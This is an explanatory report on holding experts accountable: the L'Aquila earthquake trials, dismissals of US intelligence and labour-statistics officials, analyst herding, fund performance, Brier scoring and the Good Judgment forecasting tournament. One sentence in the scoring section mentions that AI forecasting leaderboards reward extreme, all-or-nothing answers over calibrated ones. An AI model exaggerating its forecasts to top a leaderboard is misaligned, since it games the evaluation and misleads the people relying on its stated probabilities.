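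Where results do arrive, learning them may help even if nobody faces a penalty. Elston and his co-authors argue that feedback and clear standards may be enough to turn round failing departments in large public bodies, because they direct leaders' limited attention to the problem. Feedback may also account for much of the benefit in the forecasting experiment. Chang and his colleagues could not test this because they had no group that saw its scores without having to answer to anyone for them.

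## When experts are punished for unwelcome conclusions

The predictions in the forecasting experiment were checked against events, but in government a minister or president often decides who was right, and may have wanted a particular answer. If that superior punishes an expert before anyone can check the conclusion, the expert learns only what the superior wanted to hear.

### L'Aquila

In early 2009, hundreds of small tremors shook L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. A laboratory technician alarmed residents by predicting a large earthquake from measurements of radon gas, a method that seismologists consider unreliable. On 31 March the Civil Protection Department, Italy's emergency agency, brought a group of scientific advisers to the city for a meeting. The head of the department had earlier described the meeting as a media operation to calm people, in a phone call that investigators recorded.

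At the meeting, the seismologist Enzo Boschi said that a large earthquake was unlikely in the short term but that he couldn't rule it out. But Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, told a television interviewer that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were steadily releasing energy, and he agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. This reasoning was wrong because it takes about 1,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 to release as much energy as one of magnitude 6. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people.

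Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six of the advisers with manslaughter. In October 2012 the judge convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison for assessing the risk superficially and falsely reassuring people. More than 5,000 scientists had signed an open letter objecting that nobody can predict earthquakes, but the convictions were not for failing to predict one. The judge linked the defendants' conduct to 29 of the deaths. Many local families traditionally went outside after a strong tremor, and relatives testified that these victims had stayed indoors because of the reassurances. In this report's terms, the court imposed process accountability, though only after a terrible outcome.

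An appeals court acquitted the six advisers in 2014. It found that they had not departed from the science of the time and that De Bernardinis alone was to blame for the reassuring message. It cut his sentence to two years and suspended it, and Italy's highest court upheld the result in 2015.

By then the first verdict had affected other experts. The physicist Luciano Maiani, who led the national commission on major risks in 2012, resigned the day after the verdict along with several colleagues, saying the commission could not work in such conditions. In January 2013, after seismologists warned that more tremors were possible in the Garfagnana, a valley in Tuscany, local mayors told people to spend the night outdoors. No damaging earthquake followed. These anecdotes can't show how many experts refused to advise or became more cautious.

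Fear of prosecution might have changed what advisers said. Suppose a series of tremors raises the chance of a large earthquake in the next week from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. An adviser can truthfully say either that the earthquake is unlikely or that it is 100 times as likely as usual. An adviser who fears prosecution for reassuring people will choose the second description, even though there is a 99% chance that the earthquake won't come.

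The judges knew how things had turned out but had no reason to prefer either answer. The department had wanted a reassuring answer before the earthquake, when nobody was threatening the advisers with prison. The trials therefore punished experts for going along with what officials wanted, or for letting officials speak for them. In the American cases of 2025 and 2026, critics say the government punished experts for refusing to go along.

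### Dismissals in the United States

In spring 2025 the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, concluded that Venezuela's government was probably not directing Tren de Aragua, a criminal gang. President Trump had said that it was, and had relied on this claim to deport alleged members under a 1798 wartime law. The FBI partly dissented from the council's conclusion because its analysts thought some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate.

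That May, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy. According to HSToday's *Gabbard Fires ‘Deep State’ Heads of National Intelligence Council*, whistleblowers had described the two as "radically opposed to Trump". Gabbard also moved the council into her headquarters. A spokesperson quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations said the move would end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence.

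Julia Curlee, a former CIA analyst, had put the question to the council while working at the White House. In *What They Want to Hear* (2026), she writes that Gabbard's chief of staff pressed Collins to "rethink" the finding and that Collins lost his job for standing by it. Later events haven't shown that the council was wrong. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, prosecutors charged the gang's leader alongside him in a drug-trafficking case, but cooperation over drugs would not show that Maduro had directed the gang's activities in the United States.

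The second case began in June 2025, when the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated with low confidence, in a preliminary report, that American air strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months. Trump had said the strikes "obliterated" their targets. In August the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the agency's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse. Officials cited a loss of confidence in him and gave no details, while critics, including Curlee, attributed the dismissal to the report.

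It is still hard to judge how accurate that estimate was. Within weeks of the strikes, the Pentagon itself said they had delayed the programme by one to two years, but international inspectors could not get into the bombed sites to check. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, but that doesn't show how long the first strikes had delayed the programme.

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000 after receiving late replies from employers. Within hours, President Trump dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and said, without giving evidence, that she had rigged the figures to make him look bad. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal groundless and pointed out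 that the commissioner doesn't see the numbers until staff have finished preparing them.

Later and fuller data showed fewer jobs, when they should have shown more if somebody had rigged the figures against Trump. The bureau's next report revised June's small gain to a loss. In February 2026, after its annual comparison with employers' tax records, the bureau lowered its count of jobs in March 2025 by about 900,000. The White House had treated an early version of that correction as proof that the bureau was broken. The correction does show that the monthly survey had been seriously wrong, but the survey had made the economy look too strong, so the downward revisions for which McEntarfer lost her job made the figures more accurate.

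The fourth case is the 2026 cuts at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the country's 18 spy agencies. No particular finding seems to have been at issue. In June Trump made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator with no background in national security, its acting head and told him to carry out an "immediate and needed downsizing". Pulte fired six political appointees and sent 45 career officials back to their home agencies, Lillis, Cohen and Holmes reported in *Trump’s acting chief of national intelligence fires 6 political appointees*. The office lost about 200 people between 1 June and late July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026), which left it little more than half the size it had been in January 2025. Political Wire's *Trump’s Interim Spy Chief Orders 30% Cut to Staff* (2026)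 reported a further round of cuts days later.

Pulte described the people he was removing as redundant or noncritical. A source quoted in CBS News' *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies* said that those who left in June had no tasks or outdated ones. Some critics of the cuts agreed that the office was too big. But about 20 people had left the National Intelligence Council by late June, including senior officers responsible for analysis of Russia, China and Europe. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New acting intel czar Bill Pulte starts trimming staff as Trump urged* (2026), Curlee called the dismissals "performative firing" to please the president. No public evidence shows whether the people who left had been less accurate than those who stayed.

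Because presidents replace officials for many reasons, the timing of a dismissal can't prove the motive. But only McEntarfer's dismissal came with a claim about accuracy that outsiders could test, and later data contradicted the charge of rigging.

### What CIA analysts report

Dismissals could also affect people who keep their jobs. Each year the CIA's ombudsman for analytic integrity, who handles complaints of bias, surveys the agency's staff. In July 2026 Shane Harris reported in The Atlantic that the number worried about political influence on the objectivity of analysis had risen significantly since Trump returned to office. The CIA hasn't published the results, so Harris relied on descriptions from several unnamed people. The survey was voluntary, and it was unclear how many people had responded, he wrote in a passage quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Politicizing Intelligence* (2026).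 According to Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026), respondents' concerns included Gabbard's decision to strip over three dozen serving and retired officials of their security clearances.

Without the numbers, outsiders can't tell whether the rise was from 5% of respondents to 10% or from 30% to 60%. Worried people may also have been more willing to answer, or more afraid to. Analysts complained under earlier presidents too. When Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, surveyed its analysts in 2015, about 40% of those who answered said someone had tried to distort or suppress their work in the past year, according to a task force of House Republicans. The Intercept (2024) quotes a former analyst who said that under President Obama, superiors told staff to avoid terms that might prompt criticism of his policies.

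The CIA had given its analysts another reason to worry in February 2026, when it retracted or revised 19 old reports. Its director, John Ratcliffe, said in the announcement that the reports fell short of the agency's standards of impartiality, a complaint about bias rather than accuracy. According to KTVZ's *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards* (2026), the president's Intelligence Advisory Board had picked them from hundreds, and the three released to the public came from the Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations. In *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026), a statement from his office, Senator Mark Warner objected that political appointees had made judgements that belonged to intelligence professionals. Brian O'Neill, a former CIA executive, read the three reports and found no advocacy in them. In The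 Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*, he predicts that analysts will hedge and avoid risky subjects.

This kind of silence is hard to observe. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, told Reuters there was "absolutely evidence" of analysts hesitating to write on controversial topics (The Jerusalem Post, *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*). But Himes belongs to the party opposing Trump, and outsiders can't check the classified material he works with. Curlee suggests that punishing analysts helps explain why Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz seemed to surprise the White House in the 2026 war. However, the Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Trump had dismissed intelligence on how Iran was likely to react to the attacks. If so, some analysts had spoken up, and the failure lay in how the president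 used their advice.

Some experts may also change their minds. In the experiments with known audiences, people who expected a liberal or conservative listener shifted their private thoughts as well as their stated opinions. An analyst who knows what the president wants to hear could do the same without feeling pressured, and so would have nothing to report to an ombudsman.

### Accountability ping-pong

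Intelligence agencies can be blamed unfairly even when nobody prefers a particular answer. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, Tetlock and Mellers describe "accountability ping-pong", in which one set of critics attacks the agencies for missing a threat and another attacks them for a false alarm. After missing a threat, such as the September 11 attacks, an agency starts warning on weaker evidence. That eventually produces a false alarm, like the one over Iraq's weapons, and the agency becomes reluctant to warn again.

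Suppose an agency assesses 200 governments, half of which are heading for an upheaval. The evidence often looks similar in both groups, so the agency has to decide how much evidence justifies a warning.

| Agency's response | Upheavals it warns of (out of 100) | False alarms (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Warns less, after blame for false alarms | 50 | 16 |
| Warns more, after blame for a miss | 84 | 50 |
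| Learns to tell the two groups apart better | 84 | 16 |

(The figures assume that the strength of the evidence follows a bell curve in each group. The two curves are one standard deviation apart in the first two rows and two in the last.)

The first two agencies each make 66 errors, so blame has changed which errors they make but not how many. Only the third has improved, with 32 errors, and neither set of critics has reason to complain about the change. Tetlock and Mellers argue that blame also discourages this kind of improvement, because an agency under attack would rather obscure its record than give its critics more to criticize. It can do this by writing that something is "quite possible", which a reader might take to mean anything from a 10% to a 70% chance.

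One proposal is for agencies to state numerical probabilities and score their accuracy. If a senator attacked an unwelcome estimate, the agency could then show how often its past estimates had come true and ask the senator for a competing forecast. Scoring would also reveal which analysts exaggerate a danger because they want politicians to act on it. Politicians could still decide that missing a nuclear weapon is 100 times worse than a false alarm, but they would have to defend that choice in public instead of pressing analysts to raise the probability.

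A good track record would have given Collins evidence to cite in his defense, though it couldn't have settled the question about Venezuela. Nor would it help much with a superior who doesn't care about accuracy. Tetlock and Mellers consider whether politicians just use intelligence as a tool when in power and as a target when out of it. They answer that even hardened partisans have to pretend to be interested in the truth. The need to pretend may deter a politician who fears looking dishonest, but Trump dismissed McEntarfer even though her bureau openly publishes its revisions.

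### Officials who answer to nobody

The opposite danger is that protected experts will answer only to themselves. Voters can remove a president but not an intelligence analyst, and elected leaders are entitled to staff who address their questions. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, warned that policymakers will ignore analysis that is too detached from their needs. Tetlock and Mellers add that a legitimate request for a second look is hard to distinguish from pressure to change the answer; a request to "rethink" an assessment could be either.

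Analysts can also let their own politics affect their work. ODNI's *Independent IC Analytic Ombudsman's on Politicization of Intelligence*, a report on the 2020 election, found that some China analysts were reluctant to describe Chinese activities as interference because they disagreed with the Trump administration's policies. Curlee accepts that Ratcliffe's 2025 review of the intelligence assessment of Russian interference in 2016 found real faults, including a rushed timetable, but she notes that a bipartisan Senate inquiry had endorsed the assessment.

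These are good reasons for outsiders to check analysts' work and for managers to be able to remove people who do it badly, but weaker reasons for letting the person who disliked a conclusion decide alone that it was wrong. Curlee proposes that Congress require a written explanation whenever an agency withdraws a report, and an independent review whenever the head of the National Intelligence Council is removed. Directors could still overrule or dismiss analysts, but they would have to give reasons that others could examine. She doubts that any such law would restrain an administration willing to break it.

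Scoring forecasts has a similar weakness, because someone has to supply the facts they are scored against. The Bureau of Labor Statistics does this for American employment. If its staff became afraid to publish bad news, economists who had correctly forecast a recession could appear to be wrong.

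## Whether judgement is better where errors cost money

Weather forecasts offer a first test of whether people judge better when their errors cost them money. They are easier to check than employment forecasts, because anyone can see whether it rained. Government weather forecasters lose almost nothing when they are wrong, yet Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded that these forecasters can give reliable probabilities for both rain and temperature.

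Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, checked almost 13 million forecasts of the chance of rain at 734 places in the United States. Some came from the National Weather Service, a government agency, and others from private companies, including The Weather Channel, which needs to attract viewers. The table shows how much each forecaster reduced the average squared error, compared with forecasting the average frequency of rain every day.

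| | National Weather Service | The Weather Channel |
|---|---|---|
| October to March, one day ahead | 47% | 42% |
| October to March, three days ahead | 33% | 27% |
| April to September, one day ahead | 36% | 33% |
| April to September, three days ahead | 22% | 20% |

In the western states the agency had a small advantage because its forecasts looked up to three hours less far ahead, but it also did better in the Northeast, where the timing was the same. However, it understated the chance of rain on average in both halves of the year, and most of the probabilities it gave in the warmer months failed a strict statistical test of calibration. Its three-day forecasts for those months gave an average chance of rain of 16%, but it rained 22% of the time. The understatement may be partly because the agency usually didn't display a 10% chance of rain, and Bickel and colleagues counted a blank as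 zero.

The Weather Channel can lose money by displeasing its viewers, who may care about more than accuracy. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, found that the channel overstated the chance of rain, especially in the warmer months. That could be good business if people resent unexpected rain more than an unexpected dry day. In the later data, this bias had almost disappeared from the channel's next-day forecasts for those months.

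An older experiment held the stakes constant. Winkler and Murphy (1975), in *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, asked 14 government forecasters in St. Louis for the chance of rain at a given place, which they forecast every day at work, and the chance of rain at any of 20 gauges around the city. If showers are certain to hit two of the gauges but could hit any two, the chance at each gauge is 10% and the chance of rain somewhere is 100%. The forecasters were reliable on the familiar question, but their answers to the unfamiliar one were considerably too low. The same people answered both questions on the same shifts, so the most likely explanation is that they had practice and feedback on only one of them.

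### Why stakes are not on the list

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career showing that experts' intuitions fail, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and nurses whose intuitions were often excellent. They were surprised to find that they mostly agreed when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), which gives two conditions for reliable intuition. The situation must contain regular clues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. A nurse who has cared for hundreds of newborns can sense an infection before the blood test shows it, because there are early signs and the test soon confirms or corrects her judgement.

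Share prices don't meet the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, people would buy the share until its price reflected that information. Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasting in the same category, and think Tetlock's experts failed because the task was impossible.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled judgement don't include what the expert stands to lose. A penalty can make a stock-picker search harder for a pattern, but it can't create one. It also can't make up for bad feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who felt patients' tongues and predicted which of them would develop typhoid. His predictions were often right because he didn't wash his hands between patients and so infected them himself. Fining him for wrong predictions would not have shown him that he was spreading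 the disease.

In a 1992 review, James Shanteau sorted professions by whether their experienced members showed real expertise. Test pilots, astronomers and livestock judges did, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts did not. The group that showed expertise includes both test pilots, who can die from their mistakes, and astronomers, who can't, so the stakes don't explain how the professions divide.

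In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) directly tested the effect of stakes. They gave 1,236 students in Nairobi problems that commonly mislead people. (In a well-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.) Some students could earn more than a month's income for good answers, 100 times the ordinary payment. These students spent 40% longer on the problems but did only slightly better or no better. However, Enke and colleagues measured effort in a laboratory, whereas people with money at risk for years could also take a statistics course or hire someone who had taken one.

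Kahneman and Klein do give consequences a smaller role. They observe that people in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error seem to know the limits of their expertise, and refuse to give opinions outside it. Facing consequences may therefore help experts stay silent when they don't know. But their examples include weather forecasters, so clear feedback may be enough on its own.

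### Analysts and economic forecasters

If having money at stake makes people more independent, we should see it in finance. Brokerages employ security analysts to forecast companies' profits for investors, who may gain or lose a lot of money by acting on these forecasts. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and also over forecasts far from the consensus, even when those were no less accurate.

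Suppose the consensus forecast is that a company will earn $1.10 a share, and it earns $1.00. One new analyst had forecast $1.10 and another had forecast 90 cents. Both were wrong by 10 cents, but the second is in more danger. New analysts seem to understand this, since they stayed closer to the consensus than experienced analysts and were slower to publish. Scharfstein and Stein's herding model predicts roughly this behavior, which occurred even though accuracy is supposed to be worth money in the analysts' business.

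Brokerages reward accuracy. Hong and Kubik, in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that accurate analysts were more likely to move to a prestigious firm. But among equally accurate analysts, the optimistic ones had better careers. Optimism counted for more, and accuracy for less, when the analysts' own firm was underwriting the shares of a company they covered, which means selling them to investors for a fee. An underwriter profits from optimistic forecasts, so these analysts were in much the same situation as an official whose minister wants good news.

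Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts are more likely to depart from the crowd if they are experienced, work for large brokerages and have been accurate before. This seems reasonable for analysts with good records, who have more reason to trust their own evidence. But Yin and Zhang, in *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, found that analysts who were behind partway through a ranking period were more likely to become bolder in the rest of it, especially near the end. Analysts who are behind can't catch up by agreeing with the leaders, so this kind of boldness is a gamble and a poor guide to the evidence.

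In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont found that economic forecasters made more radical forecasts as they became older and better established, which seems to have made them less accurate. Lamont thinks they were managing their reputations. If so, losing the fear of dismissal made them conform less but did not improve their judgement.

*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) repeated Lamont's test with a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and got a contradictory result. Lamont's forecasts came from *Business Week*, which printed the forecasters' names, whereas the Philadelphia survey keeps them anonymous. This could explain why the results differ, since forecasters can't become famous for anonymous forecasts.

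These forecasts have another problem besides herding. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual forecasters typically overreact to their own new information. A forecaster might raise a growth forecast from 2% to 3% when the evidence justified only 2.7%. A forecaster who was herding would change too little. The average of all the forecasts does change too little, but this could happen without herding if each forecaster has only part of the news.

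### Fund managers against the index

Fund managers invest other people's money, and anyone can compare their results with an index such as the S&P 500, which tracks 500 large American companies. *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 79% of actively managed large-company funds trailed that index in 2025, and 67% did in the first half of 2026. Fees don't fully explain this, because 67% of the large-company accounts run for institutions trailed the index in 2025 even before fees (S&P Dow Jones Indices, *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard Year-End 2025*).

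S&P earns money from index funds, so it has an interest in these results. But active funds also did poorly in the research firm Morningstar's *US Active Passive Barometer* (2026), where only 38% of them survived 2025 and beat the average comparable index fund. Results vary by market, though. In the first half of 2026, only 38% of the emerging-market funds that Ganti and colleagues examined trailed their index.

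Fund managers who do well rarely keep doing well. Advisor Perspectives' *S&P Persistence Scorecard Reveals Universal Struggles for Active Strategies* (2026) reports that none of the funds investing in medium-sized companies that were in the top quarter in 2021 was still there after five years. But if a fund has to finish in the top quarter every year, luck alone would let only 1 in 256 do it four more times, which makes this result less damning than it sounds. The top half is a better test, because luck would keep about 1 in 16 funds there for four more years. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024* found that fewer funds stayed in the top half than chance would predict.

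Fund managers receive clear feedback every day, and their clients can leave, but few show any lasting skill at beating the market. This fits Kahneman and Klein's view that share prices offer almost no reliable clues. It doesn't show that fund managers know less than officials do, because a manager has to beat a price that already reflects the judgement of thousands of other professionals, whereas Tetlock's experts only had to beat random guessing.

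Fund managers also have a reason to conform. A manager who holds nearly the same shares as the index will never trail it by much, so clients may never have a reason to leave. Critics call such funds "closet indexers" because they charge for judgement that their managers hardly use.

### A scorecard for year-ahead outlooks

Every December, banks and advisory firms publish outlooks describing what could move markets in the coming year. Erika Mouynes (2026), in *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, graded 135 of them from 15 institutions, including Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and the IMF. She used a published rubric, and a second researcher independently scored every outlook. Only 16% of the outlooks named the event that went on to move markets, and only three explained how that event would affect an investor's portfolio.

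Mouynes, a former foreign minister of Panama, runs a geopolitical advisory firm, so she has a commercial interest in showing that established forecasters do badly. The public rubric and the second scorer help protect against bias, but someone still had to decide which event had moved markets each year, already knowing how that year had turned out.

The 16% is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If there are 50 plausible shocks each year and an outlook lists ten at random, it will name the right one 20% of the time, so 16% would be poor. If there are 500, a random list of ten will succeed only 2% of the time, so 16% would be impressive. The 135 outlooks are also not independent tests. Each institution contributed nine on average, and they all faced the same surprise in any one year, so if 15 institutions fail to foresee one pandemic, that counts as 15 misses.

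She attributes the poor results to outlooks giving "no odds, no deadlines, no way to lose". She writes that most big banks forecast a recession for 2023 that never came, and that savers who stayed in cash missed a 24% rise in share prices. The forecasters never had to answer for the mistake. Banks risk money when they trade, but the person who writes the outlook usually risks very little, and the bank doesn't refund readers if the forecast is wrong.

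Mouynes exaggerates slightly in saying that nobody has kept score of these outlooks, since two firms have graded their own. The risk-forecasting firm Stratfor did so in *Grading Our 2025 Annual Forecast* (2026). GZERO Media's *Top risks of 2025, reviewed* grades the outlook of its parent company, Eurasia Group. Its assessment of the first risk, a worsening lack of international leadership, begins by calling it "an easy call".

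### Owners, employees and markets

Most of the people in these studies were employees. If a $1 billion fund charges 0.7% a year and falls 2% behind the index, its investors are $20 million worse off than if they had held the index, but the firm's annual fee is only $140,000 lower. The manager worries more that clients will leave, and clients may forgive a loss that everyone else suffered too.

People who risk their own money should therefore provide a better test. In a 2000 study of 66,465 American households with accounts at a discount broker, the economists Brad Barber and Terrance Odean found that the households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%. These households bore the whole cost of their decisions and could see the results at any time, but they kept paying for trades that didn't help them. However, Ajay Khorana, Henri Servaes and Lei Wedge found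 in 2007 that funds did better when their managers had more of their own money in them. Ownership may have made those managers more careful, or they may have invested because they already had good reason to expect success.

Markets can also improve through selection, the mechanism Taleb cares about most. InvestmentNews' *Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (2026) reports that 66% of the funds that were picking large, fast-growing American companies two decades ago have since closed. But fewer than 1% of the original funds beat comparable index funds over that time, so closing the failures hasn't left a group of reliable winners.

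Selection works poorly when luck matters a lot. Suppose 500 managers each have a 55% chance of beating the index in any year, and another 500 each have a 45% chance. If clients dismiss everyone who trails the index in any year, about 34 managers will remain after five years. About 25 of them will come from the better group, so the survivors will be better on average than the original 1,000. But the clients will also have dismissed about 475 of the 500 better managers.

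Many investors have stopped paying for expert judgement. Mouynes notes that index funds now hold more American fund assets than active funds do, and that fees have fallen. This is an advantage private markets have over ministries and universities. Customers who see that experts can't beat a simple benchmark can move their money to a fund that tracks it, without persuading the experts that they were wrong. A finance ministry doesn't lose its budget to a competitor when its growth forecasts are less accurate than repeating last year's figure.

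That part of the contrast between private and public expertise holds, as does the point that prices give quick, public feedback. There is much less evidence that people in private firms judge better or follow the crowd less because money is at stake. Young analysts have much the same reasons to conform as young officials do.

Experts can get good feedback without a market. The National Weather Service has issued rain probabilities across the United States since 1965, and anyone with a rain gauge can check them. Its forecasters answer the same question every day, an advantage few other officials have.

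## Scoring experts' predictions

Other experts could get some of the feedback that weather forecasters get by also stating their predictions as probabilities. An economist who opposes a tariff might say there is an 80% chance that unemployment will be above 5% next December, and somebody would publish the economist's score when the figure came out. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, want rival camps in policy disputes to do this on the same questions. A camp that kept losing could no longer hide behind vague wording, and would have to admit its mistakes or make excuses publicly. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, say that American intelligence agencies don't systematically check how accurate their estimates are, and think the usual reasons for not doing so are mostly unfounded.

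### Honest answers and prizes

Publishing scores would do little good if people could improve their scores by saying things they didn't believe. The Brier score prevents this. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a chance p and states a chance q. The score will be 2(1 − q)² if the event happens and 2q² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects a score of

2p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q² = 2p(1 − p) + 2(q − p)².

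The first term on the right doesn't depend on what the forecaster says. The second is zero if the forecaster is honest, and grows as q moves away from p. Someone who believes 70% expects to score 0.42 by saying so, 0.50 by saying 90% and 0.60 by saying 100%. Without the squaring, the score would be the distance between the stated probability and the outcome. This person would then expect 0.42 from saying 70% and only 0.30 from saying 100%, so forecasters would have a reason to exaggerate.

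A prize for the best score gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate again. Suppose 100 people enter a contest with five unrelated questions, and all believe each event has a 70% chance. Ninety-nine of them answer 70% every time, and one answers 100%. The exaggerator has by far the worst expected score, but has a 17% chance of coming first, because that is the chance that all five events happen. Honest answers would have given the same person a 1% chance of the prize. Forecasters have a similar incentive to exaggerate in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of forecasting contests. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes this incentive on leaderboards for AI systems, where betting everything on one outcome can take first place more often than calibrated forecasts do.

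*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) proposes contests that choose a single winner without rewarding exaggeration. The basic idea is a lottery in which a better score gives a forecaster a better chance of the prize. If that chance rises linearly with the score, the forecast with the best expected score also has the best chance of winning. The drawback is that the best forecaster may not win.

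### The American intelligence tournament

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, began a four-year forecasting tournament. A National Academy of Sciences report had just urged the agencies to track the accuracy of their forecasts. Five university-based research groups competed on the same questions, and the winner was the Good Judgment Project, whose leaders included Tetlock and Mellers. (The ten-month experiment on accountability took place in its last year.)

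*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the tournament's first two years. Volunteers needed a university degree and had to complete about two hours of tests. They then gave probabilities on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. They could revise their answers until the question closed, after 102 days on average. The project showed the best scores on leaderboards, but it paid volunteers $150 for the first year and $250 for the second regardless of their accuracy.

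The project randomly assigned people to conditions. Some took about 45 minutes of training in probability, including methods such as averaging several estimates. Some worked alone, while others shared information and criticised each other's reasoning in online teams. After the first year, the project named the 60 best performers, roughly the top 2%, superforecasters and put them into five elite teams. The table gives average second-year Brier scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month.

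| | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In a team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

The superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last. People who commented more to their teammates tended to be more accurate, even though teams can fall into groupthink. The project had taught the teams how to criticise constructively, and unlike IMF economists, members could criticise one another without risking their careers.

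Tetlock and colleagues estimated that training improved forecasts by about 10%, and working in teams or markets by about another 10%. The largest gain, 35% over a plain average, came from better ways of combining the forecasts. Suppose two forecasters start from 50%, and each has a separate piece of evidence that raises the chance to 70%. Someone with both pieces should say 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 70%. The project's formula therefore moved averages further from 50%. This adjustment would be a mistake if both forecasters were relying on the same evidence.

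As a group, the superforecasters did not fall back towards the average in their second year, as we would expect them to have done if they had just been lucky in the first. Tetlock and Gardner say in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70% of superforecasters stayed in the top 2% from one year to the next, whereas by luck alone, about 2% would have. Some of this may be due to their being put in elite teams, which gave them better colleagues and a flattering title. Tetlock and colleagues suggested testing the title's effect by giving it to ordinary forecasters.

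The size of the other gains is less certain, because people could improve their scores by waiting. The project averaged each person's errors from the day of their first forecast, so someone who answered late had more news to use and wasn't scored on the hardest days. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, reanalysed data on 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from all four years. Their preferred scoring rule treats a day without a forecast as a guess that gives every answer an equal chance, and it gives later errors more weight. Under this rule, the superforecasters were still well ahead, but training and teamwork no longer made a detectable difference.

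Mellers and colleagues had considered this problem and found that training and teamwork still helped after they allowed for when people first answered and how often they updated. The two analyses partly measure different things. Schuler and colleagues consider the days when nobody gave an answer, which should matter to a minister who needs one today. The earlier analysis seems fairer for judging the quality of the answers people did give.

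### Did amateurs beat the analysts?

In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read secret intercepts. The best evidence for a claim like this came later, from a study of 139 questions asked in 2013 and 2014. The Good Judgment Project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than an internal prediction market on which the intelligence agencies' analysts traded. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the forecasting company that grew out of the project, accept that this method combined forecasts from ordinary forecasters and superforecasters, and say that nobody has data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts.

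The research consultancy Arb thinks much of the gap came from how the project combined its forecasts (*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, 2022). A market of the project's own volunteers did about as well as the analysts' market, while a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse. The researchers also chose the winning method after seeing the results, though several others were nearly as good. A commenter on the review added that nobody knows whether the analysts were answering questions in their own fields, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

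Volunteers without secret information could still match people who had it, which is striking, but this doesn't show that generalists beat specialists. Arb found very few studies that compared the two fairly, and in the best of them forecasters and health professionals did about equally well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* also found that superforecasters did about as well as specialists overall on 38 questions settled by mid-2025.

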